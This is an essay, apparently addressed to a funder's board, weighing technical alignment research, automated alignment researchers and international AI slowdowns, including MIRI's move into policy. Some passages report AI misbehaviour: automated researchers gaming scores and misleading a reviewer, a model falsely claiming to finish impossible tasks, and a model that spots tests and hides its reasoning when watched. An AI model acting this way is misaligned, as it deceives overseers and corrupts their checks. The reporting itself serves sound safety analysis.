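Suppose the benefit in this estimate is proportional to the chance that existing methods fail, which Christiano puts at about 25 per cent, and to ARC's 10 per cent chance of success. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that existing methods will fail would value ARC's work at about 1.4 points instead of 0.4. But that person probably also thinks that a fallback is harder to find. If they give ARC a 2 per cent chance, the value falls to about 0.3 points. So greater pessimism can make ARC's work more or less attractive, depending on whether the pessimism is about today's methods or the whole problem.

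### Carlsmith's defence of technical work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, supports serious efforts to restrain AI development, but he disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to effectively give up on technical progress and promote restraint almost exclusively. He thinks technical work is still "extremely worth it" for someone who expects alignment to be difficult.

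His main reason is that alignment takes time, and human researchers are too few and too slow to make the most of that time. He therefore especially emphasises making automated alignment researchers safe. Suppose governments obtain a two-year slowdown, and AI systems can do alignment research ten times as fast as people do now. Those two years could bring up to 20 years of progress, but might bring only two if nobody can trust the systems. Making the systems trustworthy raises the chance of survival after a slowdown. It could also raise the chance without one, because companies may use the same systems in the months before superintelligence.

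Christiano adds that people who plan to buy time first and do the research later may then be too busy to do it. He expects any delay to last months or years, and thinks that scarce human attention will go to immediate threats. AI systems might help with well-defined work but still produce poor strategy and poor new ideas. Research done now would give people something to build on.

This shows that abandoning technical work altogether would probably be a mistake, but not that an organisation should spend its next dollar on it. For the hypothetical pessimist Anna, a campaign was only slightly better value than research, so either could be the better choice. Carlsmith's argument is also much weaker for someone who thinks alignment would take 50 years even with automated help. He writes for himself rather than for his employer, Anthropic, but a board may want to consider that Anthropic would benefit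 from better automated researchers.

### What automated researchers have achieved

Anthropic has tested how much technical alignment research AI can already do. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the model Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

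For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could then try again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed, and fell to zero if the result on any benchmark didn't improve. The experiment disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

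The leading methods improved on all ten failures, including on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent.

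Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. Claude's figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well the method works. Researchers at frontier companies might also have done better with more time and resources. A fairer test would give people the same 48 hours and the same chances to try again that Claude had.

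Even so, the low price matters. Running five copies for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, excluding the computing power for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, since a weaker system was aligning a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

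These results all concern failures that people already know how to measure. The study appeared on an Anthropic blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the word "well-characterized" in the paper's title describes the result more accurately. Nobody tested whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. In an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents also outperformed people, in that case at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

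The automated researchers also cheated occasionally. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of them, Claude resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. This is mildly reassuring, although the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

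### Whether people can check the results

Irving helped write *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), one of the most detailed arguments against relying on automated alignment. The paper argues that automation could produce a convincing but false assurance that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. Resolution cites the paper in its launch announcement and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

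Before deploying a new system, somebody has to estimate the chance that it is safe. Nobody can test this directly by giving the system an opportunity to do serious harm, so researchers have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People often make such judgements badly. If they train AI systems to do research they approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they don't notice. In physics, a later experiment can expose such a mistake, but in alignment the first sign might be a disaster.

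Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of ten tests has a 30 per cent chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests are independent, the chance that they all miss it is about six in a million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that they share a mistaken assumption that makes them all useless, the chance that they all miss it rises to just over 5 per cent. Automated researchers make a shared mistaken assumption more likely, because copies of the same model have the same training and may overlook the same things.

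AI systems that do research can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that stores a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see from the name that it is a test. They also cite evidence that current models misreport their own work. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29 per cent of samples.

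Resolution's emphasis on theory helps with part of this problem, because a reviewer can check a proof step by step. But the reviewer still has to judge whether the proof's assumptions describe a real superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make automated researchers better at such judgements. Developers could train them on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or use scalable oversight. Both are unsolved alignment problems, so people can't leave all of alignment to machines. Until researchers make progress on them, a board has good reason to prefer automated projects whose results a person can check without trusting the AI that produced them.

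### Side effects on capabilities

An AI system that can improve a model's honesty score by trying hundreds of training methods could probably improve the model's coding score in much the same way. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and they warn that alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

Irving supposes that, after AI passes human ability, 20 per cent of attempts to make a more capable model fail, and so do 20 per cent of attempts to align one. A company can fix a model that is less capable than it hoped, but a model it fails to align may take over the world. Giving both kinds of research the same automated help could therefore make AI more powerful without giving people the same chance to correct mistakes in alignment.

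On the acceleration test, using Anna's figure of 0.2 points lost per month, a project worth 0.4 points could bring dangerous AI up to two months closer before it did more harm than good. ARC's work on random networks is unlikely to have that much effect. A general tool for automating AI research might, although companies have strong reasons to build one themselves, and they might use it only to make their models more capable. Resolution plans to publish quickly by default after checking for dangerous uses. It also hopes to share its automation tools with other safety groups, which probably requires more caution than publishing theorems.

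### The record of ambitious research

Resolution says that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build frontier models. MIRI's undisclosed research, probably the most ambitious earlier attempt, largely failed. Irving replies that few people have worked on alignment theory and they have tried few approaches, so easy discoveries may remain. That is plausible, but people may also have neglected the problem because it is hard to make progress on.

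A poor record doesn't prove that the next project will fail, and it gives a board little help in deciding whether Christiano's 10 per cent is reasonable or ten times too high. If five independent projects each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five failed would be 59 per cent, compared with 95 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance of success.

Christiano's better argument is that ARC is now making a specific bet that can be proved wrong. If it fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months. MIRI took more than two years to announce its own failure.

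### Projects for two years, ten years or a slowdown

A project's value depends on when dangerous AI arrives, so a board should ask a different question about each possibility:

| Dangerous AI arrives | Question for the project | ARC | Resolution | Automated work on known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In two years | Could a company use an unfinished version? | Probably not | Perhaps, as a warning about a flawed method | Yes |
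| In ten years | Will the work apply to the systems of that time? | Yes, if explanations can keep up with larger models | Yes, if the theory doesn't depend on today's designs | Only if people keep updating the benchmarks |
| After a slowdown | Could researchers put the extra time to good use? | Yes, to complete the missing steps | Yes, and companies could afford slower methods | Partly, but people would still need to find new failures |

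Suppose Anna is choosing between automated work on known failures and a theory project that cost the same. She guesses that the automated work would raise the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points if dangerous AI arrives in two years, 0.05 if it arrives in ten and 0.02 if it arrives after a slowdown. Her guesses for the theory project are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.6. If she thinks the three scenarios have probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the expected gain is 0.145 points from theory and 0.122 from the automated work. If she raises the probability of the two-year scenario to 70 per cent and lowers that of the ten-year scenario to 20, the expected gain from theory falls to 0.107 points and the gain from the automated work rises to 0.152.

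Anna should also ask who would have to adopt the result, and whether they would still do so if it made training five times slower. If only a company under government pressure would accept the slowdown, most of the project's value belongs in the last row of the table.

The funder of a long project needs to agree in advance on what would count as failure. The *Mike's-Eye View* says that good toy examples of finding structure in simple models would be a huge win for ARC, and that continued failure to produce any would be "a huge red flag". A funder could pay for a year of work and ask to see such an example before renewing the grant.

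## Deciding whether to back a slowdown

Many pessimists conclude that if the research can't be sped up, somebody has to slow down AI, because a theory project that needs ten years is no use if dangerous AI arrives in two. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often fail to face this argument. Some of them admit that there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by holding AI development back, but they still oppose doing so, which he says means their plan in those cases is for humanity to die.

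Pessimism about alignment doesn't by itself show that a slowdown would help. The slowdown has to last long enough for people to make AI safer and prevent more harm than it causes. Both depend on who slows down and whether their rivals do too.

### A company, a country or the world

A company can slow down on its own. If it is ahead of its rivals, it can use its lead to do safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A three-month lead gives it three months for this work. After that, it must speed up again or drop out of the race and leave other companies to build the same dangerous systems.

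*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes one such pause. OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, so it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had reported that they couldn't judge its safety. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

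Carlsmith is more hopeful about laws that bind every company in a country. Before taking a dangerous step, a company would have to give a neutral regulator a detailed argument that its next system is safe, called a safety case, and wait for approval. The companies could still compete and keep technical secrets from each other. The regulator wouldn't control any AI itself, just as aviation regulators certify planes without building them.

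Such a law wouldn't bind companies abroad, so a government that fears foreign rivals may refuse to pass it. An international agreement would remove that excuse, but international inspectors would have to study how an American system works before approving it, and the US government would expect any Chinese inspectors to take the secrets home. An agreement that stopped all development would avoid this, because nobody would have to approve anything. But Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to accept a plan with no way to resume, and he wants researchers to use the extra time to work on real AI systems.

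### Whether rivals would hold back

People often describe the competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, so both compete even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks the competition may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same.

He imagines two countries, yours and a rival. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise your rival leads. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and otherwise the world is somewhere between the one you would lead and the one your rival would.

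Your best choice depends on how much you would dislike a world led by your rival. Suppose you value a world led by your country at 100, a shared world at 80, a world led by your rival at 60 and extinction at 0. Assume also that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows the resulting expected values.

| | Your rival holds back | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
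| You hold back | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 24) ÷ 2 = 37 |

You do better by holding back if your rival holds back (72 rather than 50), and by rushing if your rival rushes (37 rather than 24). If your rival has similar preferences, this is a stag hunt, and neither country gains by secretly breaking an agreement that the other is keeping.

Suppose instead that you think a world led by your rival would be no better than extinction, and you value a shared world at 50. Holding back together is then worth 45 to you, and rushing alone is still worth 50. You do better to rush even if your rival holds back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If you always value a shared world halfway between a world you lead and one your rival leads, rushing alone becomes the better choice when you value your rival's world below about 11. So on Carlsmith's odds, a government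 gains by cheating only if it considers foreign leadership almost as bad as extinction.

But governments may not accept those odds. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes a simpler game in which building AI costs 1 unit, a country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, and a catastrophe costs everyone 10. She shows that if building brings a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, each country should copy what the other does. With the same payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, a country should not build even if the other does.

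Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little, but they show why two pessimistic governments would find it much easier to agree than two optimistic ones. A pessimistic president sees a stag hunt, one who puts the risk at 5 per cent sees a prisoner's dilemma, and one who puts it at zero may not want an agreement at all.

The best choice also depends on how much you trust your rival. With the values in the table, holding back is the better choice if you think there is at least a 37 per cent chance that your rival will hold back too. If better inspections raised your estimate of that chance from 30 to 50 per cent, your best choice would change from rushing to holding back. Carlsmith warns that distrust can be self-fulfilling, because a government that assumes its rival will cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

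Rushing isn't always the best response, even to a rival who is certain to rush. In one of Grace's models, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival does no safety work but gets half the benefit of yours. Putting everything into safety removes any chance of finishing first, but it is still the best choice in the model because making the rival's system safer is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace says the model probably isn't very good and that plausible changes to its inputs can reverse the result, but the same is true of the simpler reasoning people use to justify a race.

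### How much time to ask for

Even under a perfectly enforced slowdown, people would continue to die of ordinary causes, and civilisation would remain exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts these background risks at about 0.75 per cent a year for an individual and 0.1 per cent a year for civilisation. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he thinks waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

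Anna, the hypothetical pessimist who thinks a 20-year slowdown would add 48 points to the chance of survival, expects to gain an average of 2.4 points a year. Ben expects to gain 0.4, which is near the lower end of Carlsmith's range, but pessimists also lose less by waiting. If superintelligence has only a 10 per cent chance of going well, a year of background risk to civilisation reduces the chance of a good outcome by 0.01 points rather than 0.1. So both Anna and Ben should want a well-enforced slowdown if they care about the long-term future.

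The gain from each extra year of delay will probably shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with advocates who would stop AI until somebody has a formal proof of safety or nearly everyone agrees that it is safe. By that time, another year might add more danger than it removes.

The length of slowdown needed also depends on what people plan to do with the time. Carlsmith mainly wants it for automated alignment research, which could make progress in a few years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even today's cleverest people can't solve alignment, and would use a halt to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the technology, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. He also considers copying the working structure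 of human brains into computers, but cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this.

Long halts are much harder to enforce because AI methods keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by leaving researchers with less computing power for experiments, but automated research might speed it up.

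Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades. A board that expects alignment to need five years of automated research can therefore ask for a slowdown that may be enforceable, but nobody yet knows how to enforce the slowdown a board would have to ask for if it thought alignment needed 30 years of human research.

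### Technologies that people have held back

Grace argues that governments and scientists stop valuable technologies all the time, in reply to people who dismiss a slowdown as impossible. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments and then agreed safety guidelines. Countries also barely pursue genetically modifying humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

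Grace also thinks people in AI safety are inconsistent about ambition. They are willing to try to design a safe superintelligence before anyone builds a dangerous one, but they reject international coordination because it sounds too difficult.

Her examples are good evidence that restraint sometimes works, but weaker evidence that it would work for AI. Companies can sell each new AI model while they build the next, whereas a half-finished attempt at human cloning earns nothing. Most countries that considered building nuclear weapons gave up the idea, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which were ahead, kept their weapons. And the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against it, because the treaty had no effective way to verify compliance. A board should therefore look especially closely at how a proposed agreement would detect cheating.

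### The case against a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues in detail that governments are unlikely to achieve a global pause, and that achieving one would make things worse.

Belrose argues that alignment researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she says, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and the theories they produced were mostly useless. This objection is weaker now, because a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models, some of which deceive people and break out of test environments. It still applies to failures that only stronger systems would show. That is a reason to slow down in stages, so that researchers can study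 each new system before anyone builds the next.

#### A larger jump afterwards

Belrose also expects a pause to create an overhang, which some researchers fear could also result from avoiding useful safety work. Most proposals in 2023 restricted training AI but not developing better chips. She estimates that the amount of computing power companies can buy for the same money doubles every 2.5 years, so it would be 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. If governments ended the pause suddenly, AI could improve faster than anyone could correct its faults.

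At the same rate, companies could buy only about 1.7 times as much after a two-year pause. The objection therefore applies mainly to long pauses that end abruptly. Governments could lift the restrictions gradually, but Belrose doubts they would do this well once the pause had become a political fight.

Her argument also depends on AI improving gradually if nobody interferes. She thinks almost all the danger comes from sudden jumps, so if a jump is likely without a pause, her reasoning somewhat supports slowing down. Christiano's forecast that AI will soon speed up AI research suggests that a jump is likely. In a lecture covered in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the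 same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but it also attracts more money.

#### Less careful developers

If only some countries pause, Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to join companies elsewhere, and other governments to invest more while they have a chance to get ahead. Illegal projects inside the pausing countries could rent computers abroad. These are good reasons to doubt that one country can slow AI development for long by itself.

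A wide agreement would face less of this problem, because AI companies depend on chips that very few firms can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best chips, using specialised machines from the Dutch company ASML. Large data centres are also hard to hide. However, better methods reduce the number of chips a secret project needs, so the rules would have to become stricter over time.

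Grace adds that China could act first. If fear of China is all that stops the United States from regulating AI, the Chinese government is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

#### Power for the enforcers

Belrose fears that any authority strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. Carlsmith supports restraint, but concentration of power is also his most salient worry about it. Inspecting data centres is intrusive, but he finds the surveillance needed to ensure that nobody is secretly improving AI methods much scarier. A badly designed pause could also let authoritarian countries catch up with democracies and overtake them.

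Racing concentrates power as well, in whichever company or government wins. Carlsmith suggests giving oversight to several independent bodies and setting expiry dates for their powers. These measures would reduce the danger of concentrated power but not remove it, so a board has to weigh what remains against the danger from AI.

Suppose enforcement adds 5 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, which the board considers as bad as extinction. Anna's gain from a long slowdown falls from 48 points to 43, and Ben's from 8 to 3. Someone who puts P(doom) at 2 per cent should oppose the slowdown, because they can gain at most 2 points from it. Belrose's conclusion rests on her optimism about alignment as well as her distrust of governments. She argues that developers can examine and adjust every connection in an AI system, and that ordinary training would almost surely weaken any secret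 plan to kill its users. Christiano's evidence that some models respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly is a reason to doubt this.

#### Political will spent too soon

Other people would rather pause just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety research is most useful. If governments will tolerate only one pause, using it too early could leave none for the critical moment. A pause that seemed pointless could also cause a backlash.

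In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, because otherwise they won't be able to when it matters. Christiano thinks frontier companies' security is so weak that if one of them built a very powerful system and delayed its release, somebody might well steal the system or the methods behind it. The companies' risk assessments might also miss the moment when things began to go wrong. He would pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

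Whether to use some of the available delay early depends on how much that improves the chance that a later pause will hold. Suppose governments will tolerate 12 months of delay, and a late pause has a 30 per cent chance of holding. Saving all 12 months for later gives an expected pause of 3.6 months (12 × 0.3). If governments instead spend four months now on security and monitoring, and this raises the chance to 70 per cent, the remaining eight months give an expected 5.6. If it raises the chance only to 40 per cent, they give 3.2, and waiting would have been better. A proposal for an early slowdown should therefore list the work to be finished, such as protecting models from theft, as well as the number of months.

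### The politics of 2026

A slowdown has more public support than it once did. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Employees in the industry say the same in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as does Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Their support makes it harder to dismiss the idea as ignorance of the technology, but their companies would still lose customers and investors if they slowed down alone.

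Governments have moved much less. The US president has refused to slow AI development, and the White House's accord with AI companies is voluntary. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue about AI where their officials can discuss restraint, but neither government has to accept any limits to take part.

European leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton was due to brief them. Hinton had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and was terrified to hear Christiano say it might happen within 18 months. But the leaders had come mostly to discuss catching up with the United States and China.

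Christiano told his audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself within four years. If he is right, a campaign that needs five years to win a treaty will probably finish too late. His proposals include transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and some of that work could begin without a treaty. He also says countries and companies would take risks by avoiding AI while others used it, so a slowdown that stopped people using existing systems would be harder to defend.

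On this record, a binding agreement looks unlikely soon. Carlsmith cautions that direct evidence of danger and the effects of AI on people's lives could quickly change the political climate. He repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. That mobilisation shows how much governments can do about a threat they agree on, but they don't yet agree on the threat from AI.

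### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, as *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes it, the plan works as follows:

1. The United States and China declare all their large computing facilities.
2. Everyone stops training new models for a time, and inspectors check that data centres are only running existing ones.
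3. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that make frontier companies reveal their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models.
4. If somebody dislikes what a company is doing, the governments discuss it and may agree to ban it.

This openness would leave inspectors few secrets to steal. The models' parameters would stay private, since anyone who had them could remove a model's safeguards or use it in a covert project. But the leading country would have to give up its lead in methods, which Carlsmith expects its security officials to resist. Covert projects could also use everything the legal ones discovered.

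The plan includes a way to undo progress if the deal collapses. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. In a crisis, each would destroy its own computers rather than let the other take them. This is logical in theory, but both governments would have to put extremely valuable property within an enemy's reach.

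The slowdown that the AI Futures Project proposes is modest by some standards. In the scenario described in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, told Semafor. One of his principles, according to 80,000 Hours, is that several companies in several countries should reach similar levels of capability, so that no single AI project gains an overwhelming lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) says that the AI Futures Project also offers the plan as a response to job losses and concentrated power, which might win over people who don't share the pessimistic view of alignment.

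#### A managed slowdown or a halt

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. It worries that a halt would collapse within a decade or so and that the race would then resume in worse conditions. It cites the START nuclear arms treaties, which collapsed after thirty years. It says people should prefer Plan S if they expect an agreement to be stable and think building stronger models early on wouldn't help safety much, and Plan A if they expect an agreement to be unstable and think stronger models would be useful and safe to study.

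This explains a good deal of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by four members of MIRI's technical governance team, is closer to Plan S. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people continued to use existing AI. Someone who is very pessimistic about alignment should probably prefer this draft if they are fairly hopeful about treaties, but they have more reason to choose Plan A if they expect treaties to fail.

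Plan A's new data centres are its riskiest feature. If the deal collapsed and the computers survived, the race would resume with much more computing power than before. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the plan, argues that building the data centres makes sense only if fast growth brings large benefits, verification is reliable and the threat of destruction works. If these conditions are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent. A board could reasonably oppose the new data centres and support the rest of the plan.

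The scenario also assumes that the US government acts in its own and the world's best interests. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading companies. So the plan is useful to a government that has already decided to act, but much less useful to a campaigner trying to persuade one.

### What an organisation can buy now

Without first predicting whether governments will agree, an organisation can fund things that would make an agreement easier to reach. Many of them would be useful under Plan A, a halt or domestic law.

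**Verification methods.** Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their proposed agreement because the parties don't trust each other. Engineers could develop chips that report their location, meters that record how much work a data centre does, and records that prove how a company trained a model. A funder should ask whether a suspicious rival would believe the results, and could test this by paying engineers from several countries to try to defeat the method.

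Lawyers and technical experts can draft agreements in advance, specifying which training runs would be forbidden, how the limits would tighten as methods improved, and who could approve exceptions. Drafting costs little compared with technical research. The drafts should include a way to resume development, because a government may refuse to sign an agreement that it can't see how to end.

**Readiness after an incident.** *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post about Plan A, describes how more alarming AI systems and anxiety about jobs could lead governments to hurriedly assemble a crude agreement and improve it later. They will have little time to work out its terms. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an incident makes them willing to negotiate within three years. If preparing an agreement beforehand raises the chance that they then achieve a long slowdown from 10 to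 15 per cent, the overall chance of a long slowdown rises by one percentage point. On Anna's estimates, that adds 0.48 percentage points to the chance of survival, twice as much as her hypothetical $10 million campaign, but on Ben's it adds only 0.08.

Christiano's argument implies that protecting models from theft is part of preparing for a pause. Frontier companies can afford their own security, so a small funder would probably do better to support independent tests of that security, or standards that a regulator could later enforce.

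An organisation that backs a slowdown in public should say which kind it wants. Belrose's objections are much more serious for a pause in one country than for a gradual agreement between several, and a group that only says "pause AI" will have to defend every version. It can support an international slowdown while opposing one by its own country alone. It should also say what evidence would persuade it to let development continue. Otherwise, a government that thinks the risk is moderate may reasonably suspect that it is being asked to give up advanced AI for good.

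## Moving an organisation from research to policy and public campaigning

A research institute that decides to back a slowdown may have the wrong staff for the job. Its people know how to prove theorems and run experiments, but now they have to persuade governments. MIRI moved from research to policy and public campaigning in 2023. It has published its reasons, its budgets and an objection from one of its staff, so other boards can learn from its experience.

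### MIRI's changes of direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI (2024) described the stages that followed:

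| Period | Main work |
|---|---|
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how a system can reason and pursue goals in a world it is part of; help for alignment researchers elsewhere |
| 2017–2020 | Engineering-heavy alignment research, with most results private |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan and writing up its views |
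| From 2023 | Policy and communications ahead of research |

The engineering work needed more people, and at the end of 2017 MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years. Its leaders gave up on the engineering work in late 2020, and annual spending fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022. Individual researchers kept pursuing their own ideas, but MIRI's research leaders didn't find any of those ideas promising enough to focus the institute on.

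By 2023 MIRI had become more pessimistic about research and less pessimistic about politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and their median forecast was nine years away.

People outside the field were paying attention. Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking everyone for their P(doom).

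MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. In the earlier formula, MIRI had lowered its estimate of a0, the chance of surviving without a long slowdown. This makes each extra point of T, the chance of getting such a slowdown, more valuable. MIRI had also come to believe that T was easier to raise, but its evidence for this was weaker, because a senator who asks about extinction may still vote against a treaty.

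MIRI now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. If governments won't agree, MIRI asks them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

#### What it kept and cut

Malo Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer, became its chief executive (MIRI, *April 2024 Newsletter*). MIRI set up a communications team and a technical governance team, which studies how an international halt to AI development could work.

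In the January update, MIRI also promised to continue alignment research and expand the research team. But at the end of June, the agent foundations team left to work independently. MIRI announced this as a parting of ways, while Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. Demski had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision process and then on looking for grants and jobs. More than a month after leaving, he still had no funding.

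Some of this loss was avoidable. If six researchers each lose six months, the field loses three researcher-years of work, and a board could reduce that by deciding early and offering grants to cover the gap. MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research but no longer expects its own research to solve the problem. It says on its website that its efforts over its first two decades "failed to prevent the current emergency".

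### What the new teams produced

The change took a long time to show results. When Roko (2024) asked online what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team answered that 2024 looked quiet in large part because the institute was changing direction. A reader of MIRI's review of that year complained that it barely mentioned anything the institute had done, and was told that staff had been hiring, setting up teams, moving to a larger office and preparing long projects. MIRI's first big public success came in September 2025. That was about two years after the poll in which its researchers' median forecast was nine years until general AI, so more than a fifth of that time had passed.

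Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, with endorsements from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026 (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Reviews ranged from strong praise to dismissal. The book cost MIRI far more than it earned.

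The governance team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes four possible futures. In one, governments regulate AI as lightly as they do today. In another, one country builds advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. In the third, countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage, and in the fourth, there is an international halt to AI development. The team thinks only the halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

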